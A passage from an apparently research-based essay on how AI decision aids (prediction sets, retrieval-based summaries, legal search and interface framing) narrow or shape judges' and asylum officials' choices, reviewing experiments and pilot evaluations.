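The strict version, which required participants to choose from the list, produced higher accuracy than the lenient version at every competitive value of α. Participants in the lenient version could supply a right answer that was missing from the list, but they rarely did. They did so less often than they answered wrongly when the list contained the right answer. This comparison does not fully explain the result, because some of those wrong answers were presumably on the list too, and the strict version would not have prevented them. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is more direct evidence that requiring a choice from the list helped.

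In some cases the strict version also listed only one option, so the participant could only confirm the classifier's answer. Because this classifier was more accurate than the participants, some of the benefit of forced choice probably came from automating the decision.

To find the best α without testing every value separately, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assumed that anyone who picks the right answer from a longer list would also have picked it from a shorter one that still contained it. If so, one response shows how the same person would have done under many other settings. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, because a participant who has already judged a photograph can't judge it afresh with a different list. But except on easy photographs, people were more accurate on average with shorter lists that included the right answer, which supports a weaker version of the assumption.

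Varying a list's length from case to case can also improve decisions. A randomized trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists, which grow longer when the model is less certain, with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. People were more accurate with the conformal lists. A list that varies in length leaves more alternatives open in harder cases, and its length also shows the person how hard the case is.

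Conformal lists do not always lead to the most accurate decisions, and the exceptions are a problem for anyone who wants to use this method in court. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) construct a case with three possible answers, which have a 40, 35 and 25 per cent chance of being right. The imaginary expert never confuses the second answer with the third, but often picks the first by mistake when one of the others is right. When the first is right, the expert can only guess. With all three answers on the list, the expert is right 49 per cent of the time. The best list leaves out the first answer, even though it is the likeliest. The expert is then right 60 per cent of the time, whenever the second or third answer is correct, and always wrong in the 40 per cent of cases where the first is correct.

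This improves average accuracy. A court would find it hard to defend leaving the most likely answer off the list because judges tend to misuse that answer.

### The wildfire game

Judges often make a series of connected decisions, such as setting conditions of release, then tightening or relaxing them. The closest experiment used a computer game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a total of 16,000 rounds in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile. An AI agent that had learned the game by trial and error rated every burning tile, and the system let the player choose only among the best-rated ones.

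A parameter ε sets how much is left to the player. The system rescales the agent's ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then offers every tile whose rating is within ε of the best. Suppose four tiles have ratings of 1, 0.93, 0.60 and 0. With ε at 0.10 the player can choose between the first two, and with ε at 0.50 among the first three. With ε at 1 all four are available, which gives the player full agency. With ε at 0 only the agent's favourite remains and the player has no agency. (The actual system also adds a small random boost to every rating but the highest, so that results change smoothly as ε changes.)

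At the best setting, with ε near 0.1, players did 29.65 per cent better than people without help and 2.31 per cent better than the agent alone. The score counts the tiles that catch fire, so roughly 30 per cent fewer tiles caught fire than when people played without help.

On these figures, the agent alone would have beaten unaided players by about 28 per cent, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The players' own contribution was real but small, and it may be slightly overstated because 2.31 per cent is the margin at the best of many settings, apparently picked using the same games. Some success was also built into the design. The range of ε includes both full agency and none, so the best setting cannot do worse on average than the person alone and can hardly do worse than the agent alone. The experiment showed that a setting in between did better than both, which the design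 did not guarantee.

Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy and want tests on real tasks. Still, their result shows that narrowing the options can work for tasks other than labelling photographs, at least where the software is already much better than the people using it.

### Mistakes that the person would have avoided

Decisions can improve on average while some get worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

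In the earlier example, the person alone is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. With 95 per cent coverage, the list omits the right answer in 50 cases. If the person alone would have been right in 30 of those, the system turns all 30 into mistakes. To reach 874 right answers, it must also have corrected 104 mistakes elsewhere, since 800 − 30 + 104 = 874. The net gain of 74 is large, but the system also harmed 30 people, which is a large number.

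This calculation assumes, as before, that a shorter list never leads someone to miss a right answer that is still on it. If that holds, a designer can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. The designer only needs to record people's unaided answers and count how often they gave a right answer that the list would have left out. The designer can then lengthen the lists until that rate falls below a chosen cap. The system in the example causes harm in 3 per cent of cases, so it would meet a cap of 5 per cent but not one of 1 per cent.

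In tests on the same kind of photographs, every setting that removed any options caused some harm. The most accurate settings were not the least harmful, and a 1 per cent cap on harm excluded them. Under the weaker assumption that shorter lists help only on average, the 2024 study could only give upper and lower limits on the harm, and these were often far apart. The study also counted every mistake as equally bad.

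*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the person and the system build the list together under a rule meant to avoid counterfactual harm. In its tests, the joint lists were better than those either produced alone. This result does not show whether people make better decisions from the joint lists.

A cap on average harm is harder to justify in a court than in a photo-labelling task. In the example, 30 people lose and a different 104 gain. If one of the 30 is a defendant in jail whom an unaided judge would rightly have released, a court cannot answer that defendant's appeal by saying that the system improved decisions about others.

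### Whether the results carry over to courts

All of these experiments had an agreed standard for a good answer. A photograph either shows a cat or doesn't, and the players of the game all wanted to save the forest. Conformal prediction also needs past cases with known right answers, because its threshold is calculated from them.

This requirement is more practical than philosophical. Even if hard cases have right answers, as Dworkin believed, nobody can put those answers in the calibration data while lawyers still disagree about what they were. Only some of the questions in the burglary defendant's bail ruling meet the requirement.

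| Question in the bail case | What would settle it | Could past cases calibrate a list of answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Has the defendant missed court before? | Court records | Yes |
| Will the defendant return if released with a reminder? | What happens after release | Partly, because nobody observes it for people in detention |
| How high a risk of absence justifies detention? | A judgment about liberty and public safety | No |
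| Is electronic monitoring worth its burden in this case? | A similar judgment, applied to one person | No |

*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (Berk and Kuchibhotla, 2020) applies the method to predictions of the second kind. It uses data on 300,000 people at arraignment, an early court hearing after arrest, in one urban jurisdiction to predict whether each person, if released, would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months. The list for a defendant can contain "violent arrest", "no violent arrest", both or neither. If it contains both, the data do not favour either strongly enough to exclude the other. If it contains neither, the case is unlike the ones the system learned from.

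Requiring people to choose from a shorter list is much less useful when there are only two possible outcomes. In the photograph task, a list could rule out 13 of the 16 answers and still leave a choice among three. With two outcomes, a list either leaves a single answer or rules out nothing. A judge who had to accept the single-answer lists would be leaving those predictions entirely to the tool.

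The one-entry lists are also less reliable than they look. Berk and Kuchibhotla write that the single outcome has a 95 per cent probability of being the true one for that defendant, a reading that Hullman and colleagues warn against. A list with both outcomes always contains the true one, which raises overall coverage. If 40 per cent of lists contained both and overall coverage were 95 per cent, the other 60 per cent would be right only about 92 per cent of the time (0.55 ÷ 0.60).

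Like the cut-off for "high risk", the prediction itself depends on a value judgment. Berk and Kuchibhotla treated missing a future violent arrest as about eight times worse than predicting one that never happens. They describe this ratio as a policy choice and say it is in line with what many of the people involved in such decisions want. A different ratio would have produced different predictions from the same records. With this one, their algorithm predicted a violent arrest for 28 per cent of White defendants, though only 7.5 per cent had one, and 85 per cent of those predictions were wrong.

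Courts also have trouble collecting the known answers, because they learn whether a defendant returns only if a judge releases that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a threshold based on them may not hold for the people judges have usually detained. The judge's order also affects the outcome, since a defendant who would miss court after a simple release may attend under supervision.

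A judge may also know facts that the system has no record of, such as the burglary defendant's hospital stay. Hullman and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on the model's data may not hold for someone with more information. This weakens the argument for forced choice in particular. Participants in the photograph study saw the same picture as the classifier, so when they chose an option outside the list they were mostly relying on their own eyesight, whereas a judge who does so may be relying on evidence the system lacks.

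A list with more than one possible outcome could even push judges towards detention. Hullman and colleagues discuss a result about decision-makers who want to guard against the worst outcome. They do best to treat everything in a prediction set as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. A judge who follows this rule, and who thinks it worse to release someone who turns violent than to jail someone harmless, will detain every defendant whose list contains both outcomes, even though the list gives no reason to expect violence. A probability of violence, such as 8 per cent, would be more useful, because a list does not show which outcome is more likely.

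Prediction sets could still be used for the predictive parts of a ruling. A set that contains both outcomes could be a useful warning not to rely on the score, as long as the judge remains free to disagree and to choose any of the five orders. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) argues that the method could bring risk forecasts closer to what officials need, but leaves open whether they would accept it.

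Nobody has a record of the right orders, so the designer of a system that lists possible orders would probably calibrate it on those that judges gave in the past. The mathematical guarantee would still hold, but it would mean that the list usually contains what earlier judges would have done, whether or not they were right. The system could also leave out an unusual order altogether. If judges had chosen electronic monitoring in 3 per cent of past cases, a list that never included it could still have 97 per cent coverage.

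The same would happen with the 2018 records of ICE's New York office, where only 51 of 3,295 decisions were releases. A system calibrated on those records could leave release off every list and still include the office's decision more than 98 per cent of the time.

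## Selecting and summarising the law and the facts

Curation means selecting, ranking and summarising the facts and legal sources that the decision-maker sees. It narrows a decision when a missing fact or precedent keeps the judge from considering an order that is still available. For example, a judge who reads only that the burglary defendant "missed two court dates" may never consider supervised release, but might have thought it sufficient after reading the hospital record that explains one of the absences.

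A search can miss precedents in the same way. If a higher court has said that judges should try electronic monitoring before detention, and the search does not return that decision, monitoring looks to the judge like a favour to the defendant when it should be the starting point.

### From a case file to a paragraph

Suppose the judge detained the defendant, and the defence now files a motion for release with electronic monitoring. The file runs to 400 pages, and the judge asks an AI assistant to summarise the defendant's record of attending court. Many such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas who has tried several of these tools, divides the method into two steps in *Judging AI* (2025). The system searches a set of documents for the most relevant passages, then gives those passages and the question to a language model, which writes the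 answer. The hospital record can be lost at five points.

1. Loading. The system can search only text. Rodriguez points out that many documents in the federal courts' filing system are scans that nobody has converted into searchable text. If the hospital record is one of them, the assistant may have nothing to find.
2. Splitting. The system cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. One passage of the hospital record may contain the defendant's name and the next the dates of the stay, and neither mentions court.
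3. Retrieving. The system turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, *q* · *p* / (|*q*| |*p*|), where *q* is the list for the question and *p* the list for the passage. A question about attending court scores high against the court's own notices of absence and low against a doctor's letter.
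4. Ranking. The system keeps the passages with the best scores, say the top ten, and ignores the rest. A dozen notices and reports about the missed dates would fill all ten places.
5. Summarising. The model writes a paragraph from the ten passages. Even if the doctor's letter is among them, the model may leave it out for the sake of brevity.

Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose a relevant document gets through loading 98 per cent of the time, splitting 95 per cent, retrieval and ranking 85 per cent, and summarising 90 per cent. It then reaches the judge 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 71 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but the multiplication applies to any system that works in stages.

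Many assistants attach a link to each statement so that the judge can check it against the source. Rodriguez found the links useful when a summary seemed shallow. The links work well for catching invented or distorted statements but much less well for catching omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no link.

Some assistants work differently. Merlin, the main tool Rodriguez tested, used a language model to summarise every document, then wrote its answer from the 1,685 summaries, so it could not recover details the summaries had left out. Newer models can read a file of several hundred pages at once, which removes the ranking problem for a single case, but searching a whole library of past decisions still requires retrieval.

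Judges also select material through the questions they ask. In Wu (2026), *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, Rodriguez told the Washington Post that he might begin on a motion in an age discrimination case by uploading everything and asking the assistant to identify statements that appear discriminatory. The question is sensible, since the plaintiff's case may depend on such statements, but even a perfect answer would leave out any evidence that the employer dismissed younger staff for the same reason.

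### The same search in six databases

In *Promises and Perils*, Choe-Groves and Johns (2025), a federal judge and her law clerk, hope that AI will give judges quick access to "objective information". For legal research, this hope would be more plausible if different search systems gave roughly the same answer to the same question. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) tested whether they did, before today's AI assistants existed.

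Mart, a law librarian, ran the same 50 searches, word for word, in six databases: Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. Each search covered only the published decisions of one federal jurisdiction, so the documents searched were almost the same in all six. For each search, research assistants recorded the top ten cases from each database, 3,000 results in all, and judged whether each case was worth a closer look for a stated legal problem.

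On average, 40 per cent of the cases appeared in the top ten of only one of the six systems, and about 7 per cent appeared in the top ten of all six. Of Westlaw's top ten, 67 per cent were relevant, against 57 per cent for Lexis Advance and 40 to 45 per cent for the others. The total number of results varied even more, with one search producing 25 cases in one system and 1,730 in another.

Results also changed over time. Mart searched for "right to receive information" in 2013 and again in 2016. Seven of the ten cases Lexis returned in 2016 were new to the results, although all seven were already in the database in 2013. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order. Two judges who typed the same words into Lexis three years apart could therefore have started from different cases, even without any new decisions.

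The low overlap probably exaggerates the practical difference between the systems. A case ranked eleventh counted as missing, though a careful researcher would read further or try other search terms. Mart deliberately used the kind of search that a lawyer starts with. Different cases can also state the same rule, so two lists with no cases in common might lead to the same ruling. The judgments of relevance were also rough. When five assistants rated the same results, their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. None of this undermines the main result, which only required counting case names. Designers of different systems make different choices that determine which precedents a hurried reader sees.

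The databases in Mart's study have since changed a great deal, and some have new owners. Later tests of AI research tools have mostly examined a different question, whether the tools' answers are correct. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford checked the answers of tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. According to Wu, they found mistakes in between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, and the companies replied that their tools have improved significantly since that test in 2024. The figures are too old to describe the tools judges use now. They also count errors, and an answer with no errors can still leave out the leading case on the other side.

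According to Rodriguez, the Stanford study found that the tools had difficulty with the hierarchy of legal authority, which determines whether a court must follow a decision or can treat it only as an example. A tool with that weakness could rank a well-worded decision from another state above the one the judge has to follow.

### Whether judges cite what is easy to find

Mart's comparison shows that systems select differently, but not that selection affects judges. A randomised experiment in Ireland shows that it does. Thompson, Luo and colleagues changed how easy it was to find a summary of a precedent without changing the precedent's legal force (*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, 2024; first described in *Trial by Internet*, 2022).

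Law teachers and students at Maynooth University wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases at the time. The researchers grouped the decisions into 77 pairs that matched in area of law, year and past citations. They published one article from each pair, chosen at random, and kept the other to themselves. Then they counted how often judges cited each case up to the end of 2020, and calculated

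effect = (published after − published before) − (unpublished after − unpublished before),

where each term is the average number of citations per case per month. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as the drop in judgments during the pandemic.

Publishing an article added 0.12 citations a month to an average of 0.52, a rise of 23 per cent. A difference that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, so the overall result is suggestive at best. The result is much stronger for the High Court alone, where major cases start. Citations there rose by 0.129 a month from an average of 0.193, or 66 per cent, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The two higher courts showed no effect.

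Thompson and colleagues think workload explains the contrast. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the appeal courts had one for every 26. High Court judges must also hear witnesses and establish the facts. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the courts differ in many other ways. If it is right, whatever material is easiest to find is likely to have a strong effect on bail hearings, which are usually short and numerous.

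Judgments that cited the published cases also became slightly more similar in wording to the articles about those cases, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase remained when the researchers removed direct quotations from the articles, though it was not statistically significant in some versions of that test. So judges, or the lawyers who wrote to them, were probably using the students' text and not just following links to the original decisions.

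It is less clear who was reading Wikipedia. Thompson and colleagues point out that citations supporting the judge's conclusion increased, while citations to cases the judge rejected hardly did. They argue that both kinds should have increased if only lawyers were using Wikipedia, because lawyers on both sides would be citing the cases. But judges rarely cite a case to reject it. Before the experiment, the sampled decisions had on average 3 supporting citations, 22 neutral ones and 0.4 negative ones. The new citations were split in much the same proportions, so the difference may just reflect how rare negative citations are.

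About 86 per cent of the extra citations in the High Court were neutral, meaning that the judge mentioned the case as part of the legal background, so they are limited evidence that the articles affected decisions. Nobody measured whether any party won because of an article, and most of the articles had been online for less than eight months when the count ended. The experiment does establish that convenience affects which authorities a busy court uses, because the High Court cited the 77 cases without an article less often, although they were equally binding.

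### What summaries leave out

A summary can omit something even when every statement in it is true. Rodriguez gives an example from *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a challenge to a Texas election law. The trial involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Rodriguez compared his staff's summaries of testimony with Merlin's. Both described curbside voting, in which an election worker brings the ballot out to a voter who cannot easily enter the polling place.

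The intern reported that voters often had to wait for a worker, that a private helper had to sign an oath, and that the process could take more than 45 minutes. Merlin's summary was longer but left out all of those details. It described curbside voting as available at every polling place in Texas, taught to all election workers in Harris County, and about as secure as voting inside. A judge who read only Merlin's summary would think the procedure worked well and would miss how burdensome it could be, which the intern's summary made clear.

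Rodriguez had asked the intern to work from one witness on one day, while Merlin drew on several witnesses. The assignment may therefore explain the whole difference between the two texts, so the comparison does not show that software is worse at this than interns. He thought the intern's text was better for pasting into an opinion, and that Merlin's, which took seconds to produce, was a good introduction to the evidence.

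His later tests show how much the instructions matter. He ran them after publishing his ruling so that they could not affect it. He first asked Merlin for a full opinion on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated free speech. Two or three of the twelve pages it produced were relevant. He then wrote a detailed request for findings of fact and called the results impressive. But in that request he asked for examples of witnesses' confusion about the restriction and for findings showing how it had limited the plaintiffs' speech. He did not ask for testimony that the plaintiffs' work had gone on as before. If a judge wrote such a request before deciding a case, the resulting account would be accurate and well sourced but would cover only one side's evidence.

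The amount of material on each side may also influence an assistant. In the first test, Merlin and Rodriguez both applied the strict legal standard that the plaintiffs wanted, but Rodriguez suspects that Merlin chose it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, an account of a webinar on judges' use of AI, describes a similar concern that a general model's outline of employment discrimination law may lean towards employers, because lawyers who defend employers publish more commentary online. Neither claim is supported by a measurement.

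Figures for omissions are scarce, and the best come from the British asylum system. Officials at the Home Office, the interior ministry, decide whether to grant asylum after an interview whose transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of a tool that summarises those transcripts. Specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation does not give separate figures for the two faults.

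Officials with a summary spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups and found similar quality, and none of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced a decision. These findings offer limited reassurance because checkers had already removed the bad summaries, so the pilot tested only decisions made with good ones. People are also unreliable judges of what influenced them. Pepinsky's patrol officers followed the dispatcher's wording while believing that the choice was theirs.

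The summary tool went into general use in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that officials' checks since then have found a higher error rate than the pilot did, and that subject experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked failed, or 22 per cent. If those 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 17 and 28 per cent, well above the pilot's 9 per cent. However, the checkers may have been stricter than those in the pilot, and a "failed" summary need not have left anything out.

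These rates also cover only one ageing system. Open Rights Group identifies its model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. A current model would probably do better on the same transcripts, but an agency doesn't get that improvement until it replaces the old model, and in this case the ministry extended an old one to general use.

The harm from a bad summary depends on whether anyone also reads the transcript. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), but Illingworth writes that the summary is what the decision-maker actually reads. The pilot's figures imply that officials spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. Officials with the tool may have read the whole transcript faster because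 they already knew the outline, or they may have read less of it. If they read less, a fact missing from the summary would probably be missing from the decision too.

The pilot version's summaries were hard to check because they did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the system simple. Some officials said the extra checking cancelled most of the time saved. Only 42 per cent of those surveyed thought the summary gave the right amount of information.

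### Clerks, briefs and presentence reports

Judges have relied on other people to select law and facts for them for as long as they have had staff. Law clerks write memoranda on the cases they think matter. Lawyers' briefs leave out whatever hurts the client, as far as the rules of their profession allow. Before sentencing, a probation officer writes a presentence report on the crime and the defendant's life, and decides what to include. Rodriguez adds that a judge who wants to avoid research has always been able to copy the winning side's brief. On this view, if such selection narrows judges' discretion, it did so long before computers.

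This objection is largely correct, and it makes the right comparison. An assistant that misses one document in ten is better than an exhausted clerk who misses two in ten. But how often a source leaves things out is only part of what matters.

| Source | Can the judge question the author? | Does one supplier serve many courts? | Do the same omissions recur across cases? | Can the parties see it and answer? |
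|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's memorandum | Yes | No | Mainly within one judge's chambers | Usually not |
| Party's brief | Yes, at a hearing | No | Sometimes, but opponents can fill gaps | Yes |
| Presentence report | Yes | No, though offices share forms and training | To some extent | Mostly |
| AI summary | The judge can ask again, but gets newly written text | Often | Yes, for similar documents and questions | Usually not |

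A judge can ask a clerk whether anything in the file explains the missed court dates. The clerk may remember the hospital record, or admit to having read only the court's own notices. An AI assistant will also answer, and it can search the whole file again in seconds, but it does not remember how it wrote the first summary. Unless the system has kept a log, the model has no record of which passages it never received. With a log, the software would be easier to inspect than the clerk, because someone could read the score of every passage that missed the top ten. The Home Office's pilot summaries offered neither a follow-up search nor a log, since they came as finished documents without references.

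Reliance on a few suppliers is older than AI. Mart notes that lawyers have searched American case law through West's classification system since the 1890s. Newer products also select and summarise the facts of individual cases. Learned Hand, a company that makes an AI assistant for judges, told the Washington Post that trial courts in ten states and Michigan's Supreme Court use it, and the Los Angeles County court has begun testing it. In British asylum cases, a single ministry supplies an AI tool to all its decision-makers.

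The number of courts that share a supplier matters because of what happens when two people read the same file. Suppose a trial judge's clerk and an appeal judge's clerk each overlook an important record 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it in only 1 per cent of cases. In general, when each misses it with probability *p*, the chance that both do is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

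where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With *p* at 10 per cent, the result is 1 per cent when ρ is 0, 5.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 10 per cent when ρ is 1. If both courts use the same assistant and ask similar questions, ρ could be high, and the appeal would catch few of the trial court's omissions.

Correlated omissions also fall on the same people. Ten clerks who each forget something occasionally will spread the harm across many defendants. A system that cannot read scanned hospital records will fail every defendant whose excuse is in one, in every court that uses it, even while its average accuracy remains excellent. Clerks share blind spots too, because they attended similar law schools and searched the same databases, so the correlation between their omissions (ρ) was never zero. A shared fault is easier to correct once somebody finds it, because one repair fixes it everywhere,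 whereas nobody can retrain a thousand clerks overnight. Mart advised searching in more than one system. This works because different systems omit different things, so a court that buys only one assistant loses that protection.

The parties are often best placed to notice an omission, as when a summary leaves out a defendant's hospital stay. Each side receives the other's briefs and can answer them. Federal rules give the defence a presentence report at least 35 days before sentencing and 14 days to object, and the probation officer must pass any unresolved objections to the judge. Some material, such as confidential sources, stays out of the report. The parties do not see a clerk's memorandum, and few people think they should. An AI summary that a judge reads in chambers most resembles that memorandum, so secrecy alone is not a reason to object to it.

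But in court, the judge reads the parties' public briefs as well as the secret summary. If the assistant drops the hospital record, the defence motion will probably put it on the first page, and the prosecutor can point out whatever the defence leaves out. That protection is weaker for a defendant who has no lawyer, or whose lawyer has had five minutes to prepare. It is weaker still in an office where no one argues the other side. An asylum seeker in Britain may correct the record of the interview but, as Illingworth reports, never sees the summary made from it. In a legal opinion quoted by EIN, a British immigration law information service, three barristers warned that the tools may "filter out" crucial information and that applicants do not know an AI system is involved. An applicant who described a period of detention at the interview would see no reason to mention it again before the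 decision, even if the summary left it out.

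## Framing the choice

Framing means describing or grouping the same facts and options in a way that affects which option seems right. Unlike curation, it doesn't require leaving anything out, so the bail judge may still have the hospital record, both missed court dates and all five orders on one screen. It also differs from recommendation because the tool need not urge any outcome. Suppose one court's software puts supervised release, electronic monitoring and money bail under "release with conditions", while another's puts monitoring, money bail and detention under "restrictive orders". Both screens show all five orders and describe them accurately, but monitoring looks mild on the first and harsh on the second.

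Every presentation of a case has some frame. A sentencing form, for instance, has to ask for months, years or some other unit. Since there is no unframed version to compare against, researchers give people the same case in different frames and see whether their decisions differ.

### Numbers that come first

Anchoring is the tendency of a later judgment to shift toward a number or proposal seen first. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for anchoring and four other common errors of judgment. Guthrie (2007) describes the design in *Misjudging*. The judges read about an electrician who lost the use of his legs when a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him, and they had to set his compensation. A control group of 66 judges named an amount without any earlier step. Another 50 first ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which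 the company argued that the claim fell short of $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear such a case. The motion clearly had no merit, and all but two of the judges who ruled on it denied it. Even so, this group awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 in the control group.

One way to express the size of the pull is as a weight *w* in

award with anchor = award without it + *w* × (anchor − award without it).

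Here *w* is 0.31, as if the judges had given almost a third of the weight to a figure they had just rejected. In a later experiment, the same researchers told some judges that an injured plaintiff had demanded $10 million in settlement talks, a demand that judges must ignore at trial. The average award rose from $808,000 to $2,210,000, a weight of 0.15. The median rose much less, from $700,000 to $1 million, so a minority of very large awards probably accounts for much of the difference between the averages.

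The experiment closest to software design varied the unit printed on a form. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, asked judges to sentence a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar. The blank had "years" printed beside it for some judges and "months" for the others. The 71 judges who answered in years gave an average of 9.7 years, while the 60 who answered in months gave the equivalent of 5.5 years. Only one of those 60 went above 12.5 years, the 75th percentile for the judges who answered in years.

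This was one of four studies involving more than 600 trial judges in three countries, and anchoring appeared in the others too. Judges awarded more compensation after reading about a legal cap on awards, and their sentences for two offenders depended on which offender they sentenced first. Court software often sets both the order of cases and the unit, usually for reasons unrelated to the outcome. However, Rachlinski and his co-authors suspect that judges get used to whichever unit their own courts use, so its effect may fade over time.

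Psychologists disagree about why anchors work. One explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, and another is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. A third, which fits the months-and-years result best, is that people have a fairly stable sense of how large or serious something is but no stable way of turning that sense into a number. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had just estimated the weight of a raccoon gave lower figures for the weight of a giraffe, though their estimates of its height did not change. If judges are similar, a number on a screen could lengthen a sentence without making the crime seem any worse, so the judge would notice nothing unusual.

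The evidence has weaknesses. These judges were answering questionnaires at conferences, with no lawyers or defendant in front of them. Rachlinski and his co-authors concede that most of the anchors could also have carried some information. For example, a company that calls a claim tiny may know something about it. In a German experiment, judges rolled dice before choosing a sentence and the total influenced their choice, but a judge asked to roll dice may not take the exercise seriously. There is less evidence from real cases. Rachlinski and his co-authors cite a study of Maryland courts in which errors on sentencing forms produced mistaken recommendations, and the judges' sentences shifted with the mistakes.

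### The same outcome as a gain or a loss

People generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and will gamble to avoid a certain loss. A tool can often describe one outcome either way. The 2001 study tested this with a copyright dispute over $200,000, which Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, set out in full. Each side had a 50 per cent chance of winning and would pay $50,000 in legal fees if the case went to trial. Half the judges considered a $60,000 offer to the plaintiff, whose expected result at trial was

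0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000.

The other half considered a demand that the defendant pay $140,000. The defendant's expected cost at trial was

0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000.

Settling was therefore $10,000 better for either side than going to trial. The judges were still more likely to favour settlement for the plaintiff, who would gain a guaranteed sum, than for the defendant, who would lose one. The difference was smaller than among other people given similar problems.

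A study of 38 administrative law judges in New York City found a larger effect. A rent of $1,000 with a $50 surcharge for paying by credit card can result in the same prices as a rent of $1,050 with a $50 discount for paying cash. Among judges who assessed the surcharge, 47 per cent called it unfair, compared with 5 per cent who objected among those who assessed the discount. With half the judges in each group, those percentages correspond to nine judges and one judge, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

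Rachlinski and Wistrich then ran eight studies that, unlike those two, asked judges to rule on a legal claim. They report that the judges, 1,186 in total, treated gains and losses very differently. The researchers also acknowledge that reviews of the wider research find small or moderate framing effects on average, and that some critics think loss aversion is overstated.

In the burglary case, whether electronic monitoring looks like a gain or a loss depends on where the judge starts. If the software opens with detention already selected, monitoring looks like a concession to the defendant, but if it opens with release on a promise to return, monitoring looks like a loss of liberty that needs justifying. The federal rule that a judge must choose the least restrictive sufficient conditions implies starting from release, so a screen that opens with detention would work against the rule. None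 of the experiments on judges compared these two starting points.

### How one option changes the appeal of another

A list can also act as a frame, because people judge each option partly by its neighbours. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a more extreme option makes it the middle choice. Take 100 imaginary judges choosing between supervised release and electronic monitoring, of whom 60 choose supervised release and 40 choose monitoring. Now add detention to the list. A few judges may move to detention, but one who prefers supervised release to monitoring has no obvious reason to switch to monitoring. The number who choose it should therefore satisfy

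monitoring (longer list) ≤ monitoring (shorter list).

If 45 judges choose supervised release from the longer list, 50 choose monitoring and 5 choose detention, their choices break this rule. Ten more judges choose monitoring than before, apparently because it now looks moderate.

In the contrast effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more attractive. Suppose a judge is torn between $2,000 bail and supervised release with a weekly telephone call. Somebody adds a third option, supervised release with a weekly visit to an office two hours away, which is harder on the defendant and gives the court no more information. Hardly any judge would choose the visits, but they make the telephone calls look sensible by comparison. Bail gets no such advantage because the list doesn't include a worse version of it.

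Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, found both effects in five experiments on legal choices. People evaluated the same option more favourably when it was intermediate than when it was extreme, and also when the list contained a similar but clearly inferior option. Both results contradict the standard theory of choice, in which each option has a fixed value to the chooser, so the ranking of any two does not depend on what else is available. *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* explains both effects, as well as anchoring and the settlement result, by proposing that judges give too much weight to whatever stands out, which depends on what they are comparing. The explanation is a mathematical model built to fit earlier experiments, so it adds no new evidence that judges behave this way.

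A longer list of options can sometimes be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who didn't know that the law allowed detention for this kind of burglary may infer from seeing it on the list that the legislature takes the offence seriously. But an experienced bail judge already knows which orders are lawful, so seeing detention on a software menu adds nothing to what the judge knows about the offence.

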